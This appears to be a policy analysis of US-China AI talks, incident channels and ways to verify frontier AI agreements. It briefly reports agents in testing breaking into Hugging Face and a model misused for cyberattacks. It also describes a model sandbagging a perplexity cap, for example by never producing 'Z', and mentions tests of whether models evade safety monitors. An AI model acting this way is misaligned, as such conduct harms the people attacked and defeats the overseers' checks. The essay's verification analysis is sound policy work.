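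The two delegations came to discuss different things. The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of advanced AI, and said afterwards that they had raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese delegates argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules and complained about American export controls. American officials had told reporters beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation. The meeting produced no joint statement and no date for another.

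The controls dated from October 2022, when the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced chips for training AI and equipment for making them. A model's abilities depend heavily on computing power. Beijing saw the Americans as offering to discuss the safety of a technology while trying to stop China from building it.

Officials talked about a second round that summer, but it never took place. The next result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

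Neither country had to change anything it was known to be doing. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still detect a supposed attack, judge how reliable the warning is and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would then mainly be deciding whether to believe the software. Still, China accepted the statement four months after it began refusing to discuss its nuclear forces in July. Even with nuclear talks suspended, it was evidently willing to make a promise that required no disclosure or cuts.

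### Eighteen months without a new agreement

Two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States extended its export controls to advanced memory chips. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the following month the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. Trump and Xi met at an air base in South Korea that October and agreed to a trade truce, but did not restart the AI talks.

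The trade war of 2025 is a more likely cause of the gap in talks than the change of president, because the two governments discussed little else until they reached a truce. The Geneva process had already been stalled for eight months when Trump took office, and he later revived the talks.

At a summit during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two countries agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The agreement was vague. DigiChina's editors described the promise of the new channels as uncertain in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by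 it. The United States promoted deals in its summary, while China promoted a doctrine for the relationship. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful and thought the summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework.

### From a trade meeting to an incident channel

The talks resumed as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices for their eighth round of economic consultations, with AI on the agenda alongside tariffs and rare earths. According to an Axios report relayed by ifeng, a senior American official said it made sense for the Treasury to lead because Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were already in charge of dealings with China.

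Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent, however, told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

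China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It did not mention a channel. The first government talks on AI had been in Geneva two years earlier, so this dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism. The ministry named He and Bessent as the leads, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported.

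Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last afternoon, he and Trump still appeared to have finished without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described the summit that way. Late on the night of the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. China confirmed both the next day.

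### Two texts, two names

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI one after the other, and they are short enough to compare word by word.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
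| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Lead ministry | Not named | Not named |

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title does not imply that the dialogue covers only future systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. If so, Beijing did not follow that agreement on the day it announced the dialogue, when Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred only to "artificial intelligence".

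The difference in dates could matter more than the name. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Unlike the American passage, a separate Chinese summary of the leaders' conversation says that they could "continue" their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and that AI must stay under human control.

Both texts leave out almost everything a channel would need to work, including a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. The AI passages also omit military uses of AI, export controls and model theft, the three subjects the governments disagree on most.

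Choosing He Lifeng as a lead has advantages, since he is a vice premier and Politburo member, far senior to the diplomat China sent to Geneva. But neither he nor Bessent commands any armed forces. At the same summit, the two countries separately agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries. It isn't clear which channel an official should use if a Chinese naval drone with faulty software rams an American ship.

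### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit, and discussed AI. There appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue that month, or of any exchange of testing methods. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but neither is known to have said so.

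The next day Bessent announced a result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes it in three ways that differ in meaning.

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every use of military AI, including a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself |
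| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large operations only |
| No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved" | The order to begin, but not necessarily what follows |

The first version would forbid weapons that both countries already own. Any armed force could easily accept the last, since no government is known to let software start a war. Washington seems to have meant one of the looser versions. A few hours after Bessent spoke, the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended with a text that American delegates had helped to weaken that week.

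China has not confirmed the pledge on military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions none of the three. The new pledge is therefore weaker than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a broader agreement, but Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

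### Why Washington hesitated

American officials worry first about their lead. Trump said in September, after agreeing to the alert system, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC in November that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument, familiar from leading states, would be a strong reason to refuse a cap on capabilities but a poor one to refuse a telephone line, which would not slow research. Consistent with this, Washington proposed the line itself and offered no cap.

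The fear of giving away information is more relevant to talks. Suppose American officials want to explain how they check whether a model can break into a power company's network. A general description of the test reveals little. The full test would include the tasks, the tools given to the model and the level of success that caused concern. A Chinese laboratory could use all of this to train a better attacker. The full test would also show which dangers the officials had not thought to test for. They can limit these risks by withholding details, but the more they withhold, the less useful the exchange of "best practices" becomes.

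Some in Washington suspect that China would use talks to gain time or to win relief from the chip controls. Trachtenberg makes a similar complaint about arms control in general, that American governments hold back their own programmes while they negotiate. So far the evidence suggests that the dialogue has not delayed new American controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

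### Why Beijing hesitated

The export controls were China's main complaint in Geneva, and they have become stricter since. China nevertheless agreed in 2026 to a dialogue that left them out. It may have been able to raise them elsewhere, now that the two countries were negotiating AI and trade together. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. A government that expects to depend less on American chips has less reason to make access to them a condition for talks, although Bessent thought China was still many years behind.

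Chinese officials also suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. In the week before the New York meeting, the Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic", as ifeng reported. A pause would favour the leading country if it preserved that country's lead. Yet the Trump administration had rejected the same calls. Because both governments were determined to keep building, each could discuss accidents without fearing that the other would push for a pause.

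Asia Times reported another explanation from Chinese commentators, who thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. They also expected tighter American controls, which came with the November chip rules. The two beliefs are compatible, since a government worried about falling behind might try both diplomacy and restriction.

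The Chinese government's reluctance to discuss its own military use of AI is harder to document. Beijing acknowledged to the United Nations in 2021 that military AI could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance, but it has published little about how its forces use the technology. A dialogue run by economic officials lets China discuss rogue software and criminals without involving its armed forces. That would explain the missing sentence in the Shenzhen summary, though Chinese officials may also have considered Bessent's version inaccurate or too informal to publish.

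### Copied models and smuggled chips

Two disputes in 2026 show how little the governments trusted each other while they were arranging these talks. One concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but American companies' terms restrict using it to build competitors.

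Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups in a memo of "industrial-scale" theft of American companies' most advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in an advisory reported by The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that, during talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

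The other dispute is over chips that reach China despite the controls. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned later that month, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the rules, and that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Many in Congress take smuggling as proof that China will evade any rule it can, while in China the controls themselves look hostile.

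These quarrels would be a serious obstacle to an agreement that relied on either side's word about its models or computing power, but they did not prevent the incident channel. The United States accused six Chinese companies of copying on 8 September, proposed the channel on the 20th and announced it on the 25th. By the test applied to earlier cases, distrust does not explain why the two governments had not talked before, since it was at least as deep when they began talking, but it more plausibly explains why they agreed to so little.

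### A measure that limits nothing

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. She observes that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement.

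Schelling and Halperin would probably have called a hotline arms control, since they defined the term more broadly than Lonergan. But Lonergan's distinction is useful for judging success. A channel that sets no limits fails if nobody uses it or if the recipient does not believe the message, but not if China trains a larger model.

An invented example shows how an alert could help. Suppose AI agents running in a Chinese data centre break into American hospitals, and American officials initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the Chinese government ordered it. Suppose also that China would send an alert after 80 per cent of genuine accidents.

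| If China would also send a false "accident" warning after | Chance of a deliberate attack, given a warning | Chance of a deliberate attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of deliberate attacks | 10% | 63% |
| 50% of deliberate attacks | 21% | 52% |
| 80% of deliberate attacks | 30% | 30% |

If China rarely lies, a warning greatly reduces Washington's fear of a deliberate attack. If China would send a warning after attacks as often as after accidents, a warning gives Washington no information about which has occurred. Once a working channel exists, China's failure to use it looks suspicious, and in the first row silence raises the chance of a deliberate attack from 30 to 63 per cent. China has often left American calls unanswered in military crises. If it also stayed silent after an AI incident for bureaucratic reasons, the channel could make a misunderstanding worse.

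A government also cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If the target had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of American programs attacking it at once, and officials in Washington would have depended on OpenAI for an explanation. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the break-in. That may be fair, but it would not reassure a foreign government still under attack.

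Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their piece that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Regular tests of the AI channel would help officials interpret silence, because they would learn how long a reply normally takes. The Cold War hotline was useful partly because operators in Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every day. The two governments have not said in anything they have published whether they will test the AI channel.

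### Talks as a source of intelligence

Former American officials have made a more self-interested case for the dialogue, telling the South China Morning Post in July that it could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reports. In September, Bessent described the aim more diplomatically as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

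Even guarded talks can be informative. If Chinese officials ask repeatedly about runaway agents, their own laboratories may have had trouble with them. The delegation list shows which ministries have influence over AI, and a technical question that no delegate can answer shows a gap in the delegation's knowledge. Spies or satellites could provide some of this information, but satellite images cannot show what worries an official.

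The nuclear talks of November 2023, from which the Americans learned nothing new, are a discouraging precedent. Chinese officials can read the South China Morning Post, and if they read there that Americans value talks as a source of intelligence, they have reason to send diplomats who know little. China's choice of an expert on North America to lead its delegation in Geneva may have been such a precaution, though it may only reflect how the Foreign Ministry divides its work.

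American officials would also reveal their worries through their questions, and if the United States is ahead, it has more to lose from a frank technical conversation. But American companies already publish long reports on the dangers of their models, which disclose far more about the models than officials would need to say in such a meeting. Most of the information a dialogue could add is about governments, and the United States has more to gain from that because China's government is more secretive.

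### What changed in 2026?

The leaders agreed in Beijing in May to resume talks, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in did not prompt that agreement. It probably influenced what they discussed. In September Bessent listed runaway agents among the main risks on which he wanted a common understanding.

Growing cyber capability fits the timing better. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. By November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Bessent's list of risks also included non-state actors in cyberspace, who could threaten both countries. The two governments therefore share an interest in warnings about criminals, but not in restraining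 their own intelligence services, which value the same capability. The published texts contain no provision for such restraint.

The leaders' interests best explain the timing of the AI talks. The talks resumed when Trump and Xi were trying to repair relations after the trade war, and advanced whenever they met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the hand-holding and brief hug at their third meeting of the year. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Xi was hosting a summit at which he wanted to look like a responsible statesman. An AI dialogue gave both of them something to announce. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China likewise reopens its military hotlines when relations improve.

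The talks' modest scope cannot explain the change, because the Geneva meeting was just as modest. It may explain why the dialogue has survived so far. China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not publicly suspend the AI dialogue over the chip rules of November 2026. Ending an exchange of views would have put little pressure on Washington and would have spoiled Xi's summit three days later. The chip rules may be why no separate session took place that month, but neither government has said so.

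The two governments have placed the AI dialogue inside their trade talks, which made it easier to start but also easier for either side to use as leverage. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington would test the détente. If the truce lapses and the AI dialogue stops with it, the cause will be the use of the dialogue as leverage. If the dialogue continued through a new tariff war, that would be better evidence that both governments value it for its own sake.

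## What a frontier AI agreement would have to reveal

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 lets each government decide what to tell the other. Under a stronger agreement on frontier AI, they would give up some of that choice. How much they would give up depends on what the agreement covers, because proving that a model passed a safety test takes different evidence from proving that nobody trained a larger one.

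### Four possible agreements

| Agreement | What a party must disclose | What a rival could learn beyond that | Could satellites and spies check it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious incidents | What went wrong, and whether it is under control | How the system fails, and how fast the government noticed | Partly, once the damage is visible |
| Safety tests before release | Which model the developer tested, and the results | The model's strengths, and dangers the testers overlooked | Partly for models on sale, hardly at all for unreleased ones |
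| Limits on particular military uses | Where the armed forces use AI, and who takes the final decision | Targeting methods and command procedures | Hardly at all |
| Limits on training the most capable models | Where the chips are, how many there are and what they computed | Training methods, and the work of other customers on the same site | Large sites, yes; what they are computing, mostly no |

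A vague incident warning is of little use. If a runaway agent is breaking into hospitals, the hospitals need to know which software flaw it is exploiting to fix it. But the government sending the warning may have an intelligence service that is using the same flaw, so even an agreement with no inspections can tempt a government to withhold information.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a safety-testing rule that would require developers to measure how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, they would have to deal with it before releasing the model widely. A rival could check some of this alone by questioning models that are on sale, but it could not do this with models that companies keep for their own staff. One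 example is the strongest system on a chart that Anthropic published in December 2026, which the company used only internally, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

Verifying limits on military uses would expose the most sensitive information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, with AI organising the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into this network. To confirm that a person still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, a Chinese inspector would have to see how warnings reach the president and how long he has to consider them, which no government is likely to show a rival.

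States would give up more by accepting a limit on training than a limit on one military use, but a training limit is easier to verify because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy to a few drives and hide. Verification would therefore have to detect training while it is under way, much as a ban on multiple-warhead missiles could have worked only by stopping the flight tests.

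### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to end up in their "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose military versions look like civilian ones. This seems right for the models themselves. A model used to plan military supplies and one used to plan supermarket deliveries are both files of numbers. Developers train them on the same kind of chips and run them in the same kind of building. Converting one to do the other's work may take only new instructions or a little extra training.

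Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied the same framework to general-purpose models while working at OpenAI. He rates their integration as high and their distinguishability as fairly low, citing the example of a medical model that an army adapts to triage its wounded. He also looks separately at what goes into a model, what it can do, how people use it and who deploys it. Military and civilian purposes are hard to separate at each point, but he considers computing power the most promising place to try.

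Inspecting chips would not show their purpose either, because the same machines can simulate the climate or a war, as Hickey notes. But outsiders can count chips, because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. And a cap on all training above a certain size would make the purpose irrelevant, just as an interwar ban on all motor vehicles would have covered disguised tanks. The cap would do less economic damage than the vehicle ban, because existing models and smaller new ones would stay in use, but civilian research would lose the more capable models that the cap prevented.

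High integration becomes a problem once inspectors enter a data centre. Banks, hospitals and government departments may rent machines in the same building, and an inspector who can read what the chips are doing may also see their data. Chips and data centres sit at the edge of the dead zone because counting them exposes fairly little, but examining the computations they run could expose a great deal.

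Even a full record of the computing would not show whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, which experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. They see no equivalent for AI that could detect harmful behaviour before it occurs, and they do not think research into how models work internally is mature enough to provide one.

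### Finding and counting the chips

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared computing was what it claimed and that no undeclared computing is going on elsewhere. A chip registry helps mainly with detecting undeclared computing. Each factory would record a serial number for every advanced chip, owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask to see the chips.

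Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly diverted 3,200, inspectors who asked to see 935 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They would learn where the chips were but nothing about the models.

Random checks can't find chips that were never on the list, which might include chips sold before the registry began, chips from an undeclared factory, and smuggled chips. If smuggling has taken place, as Nvidia's chief executive believes, an honest Chinese declaration would list machines that American law had forbidden Chinese companies to buy, and Washington could use the list to trace the smugglers. The two governments could agree on an amnesty, but Congress might reject it.

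The parties would also have to define an AI chip. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". If the registry covered only chips above a certain speed, manufacturers could make slightly slower chips and sell more of them.

Satellites can add some information without anyone's consent. They can show the rows of cooling equipment and the large power connection that a big data centre needs, and heat images can suggest whether it is running. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because the images are less robust than other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* is more pessimistic about finding secret sites and recommends tracking the chips instead.

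A rough calculation shows why hidden sites are a problem. The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. Assume a country uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. Assume also that training achieves 40 per cent of that peak and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling.

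| Size of the training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts stands out on a power grid, but one that draws 4.5 megawatts would not, because many ordinary factories use that much. Newer chips would reduce the power needed for the same work. A government could also split the work between several buildings, though the connections between them would slow it down.

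### Checking the work without seeing the model

At declared sites, inspectors instead have to compare what the chips did with what their owner reported. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A scheme combining them might work as follows.

1. The company keeps a record of each large job, including copies of the model saved along the way. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, a short number that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
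2. Devices that both governments have examined copy some of the traffic on the cables between the chips. Alternatively, security features inside the chips log what they do.
3. A small, separate group of computers, which both sides guard, re-runs randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compares the results.
4. Power meters estimate how much work the whole site did, so that inspectors can see whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

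The guarded computers need to report only whether the results match, so inspectors would not have to see the model. Similarly, the X-ray machine of 1987 let inspectors identify a missile without opening its canister.

Each step can fail. Chips may give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheater can try to hide within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

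Small errors in the power estimate also matter. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error would leave room for 5,000 chips to work undetected, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs in about two months. If inspectors tightened the test, they would accuse more honest companies. A monthly test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of compliant sites would produce two false accusations a month across 200 data centres. Panda advises against planning verification around the worst case. A government that demanded certainty here would get either no agreement or constant disputes.

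Both sides would also have reason to suspect the monitoring equipment. Chinese officials would wonder whether an American-designed chip that logs its own activity also sends data to Washington, and American officials would wonder whether Chinese engineers had altered it. According to Baker and colleagues, monitoring features built into chips could show most clearly how the chips are used, but untrusted suppliers are a severe security problem and insecure chips might need replacing. External devices could be added to existing machines, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

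China might still accept such devices in return for better access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could drop some country-wide bans and still achieve their security aims. American companies would also earn more. Dropping those bans would be a real concession to China, though it loses value as China builds its own chips.

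### Informers, inspectors and outsiders

The methods closest to ready rely on people. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and staff interviews as relatively simple. States can also spy without an agreement. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work, since an AI project run by a few loyal engineers may produce no informers. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would also take a much greater personal risk than an American engineer who did the same.

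In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the devices on or near the chips until research and testing had made substantial progress. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and still found the technical tools unready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, though better tools would let the data centres reopen.

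Verifying that a data centre is idle is much easier than verifying what a busy one is computing. A cold roof and a low power reading suggest that nothing large is running, and neither reveals a trade secret. Governments could therefore disclose less by accepting a cruder, more expensive ban that keeps whole data centres idle. The sophisticated devices are meant to avoid that expense, which is difficult because they must distinguish permitted from forbidden computing on the same machines.

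Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would stop a party from using delays to avoid scrutiny, but as Iraq showed, a party may obstruct even when it has no weapons to hide.

An impartial third party could limit what each side reveals to the other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan, under which the company will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But a company can choose evaluators it trusts, while Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the same people. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq would make agreement harder.

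AI auditors would also be hard to trust because those with the expertise to detect cheating would be the best able to steal secrets. An inspector at a missile base might remember the layout of the site but could not leave with a missile. In AI, some of the most valuable secrets are ideas, such as a better way to train a model, and an expert who understood one could reproduce it from memory.

Researchers from both countries have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and recommends starting the technical work even when a political opening looks unlikely. Work on the INF Treaty's factory-gate monitoring began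 years before the signing, which supports this advice.

### When training needs fewer chips

All the methods that track chips assume that a dangerous model needs many of them. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the company used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

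McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss some capable models, and noted that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. In the calculation above, that reduces the run inspectors must find from 32,000 chips to 3,200. Another fourfold gain in efficiency would reduce the equivalent run to 800 chips, too few for the scheme by Baker and colleagues, which was designed for jobs that use thousands of chips over several months.

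backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous forum post, draws the gloomy conclusion that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. A reply points out that McCandlish spoke only of most models, so the largest ones may have used more. That is a fair correction, but it offers limited comfort. Even if the best model of 2026 needed 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, better algorithms would let a later developer match it with less. A fixed threshold would have to fall repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more companies and more ordinary research under inspection.

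The episode also suggests that unilateral monitoring can show little. Outsiders had plenty of public information about Anthropic and still overestimated its training runs. Intelligence agencies may have done better, but they too would have had difficulty inferring what the chips were doing from buildings and electricity.

### A dispute over what to measure

If computing power is an unreliable guide, an agreement could limit what models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic spent two weeks in late 2026 arguing about how to measure that. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on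 how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over N fragments

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely options. Better prediction lowers perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

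Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Faisal reports the figures.

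| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worried that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

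Such a limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent of the frontier rate). This would mean that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, although Ivanov is far from certain that the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

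Comparing companies is also difficult because scores depend on the data and on how each model divides text into fragments, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) explains. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same texts.

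An agreement between governments could use the same method. A guarded computer would run each model on texts that neither side had seen and report one number. The rival would learn roughly how advanced the model was, but not how to build it. Pachocki admits that publishing such numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but OpenAI published them anyway, so at least one company considers this disclosure acceptable.

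A cap on capability measured by perplexity works only if the developer is honest. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. If the test contains a Z, the model will have given it a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. The model would appear incapable and pass under any cap, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Reporting a single number would reveal very little, but checking that it was genuine would reveal some of the most valuable secrets a company has. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore severe for rivals, though mild for parties that trust each other.

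More complete measures would require more access. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. To measure that speedup, auditors would have to know how a company's researchers work, which they could not learn by testing a model in isolation.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better methods that they could not yet use on a large scale. This would matter particularly between states, because a rival might steal the methods, or the country that had them might leave the agreement and advance very quickly. Preventing this would mean limiting research, which would be even harder to monitor than training. They still support the cap because they expect that the benefit of the extra time would outweigh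 the harm from the later acceleration, and that laboratories could improve the standard once they had one.

### How close are the military secrets?

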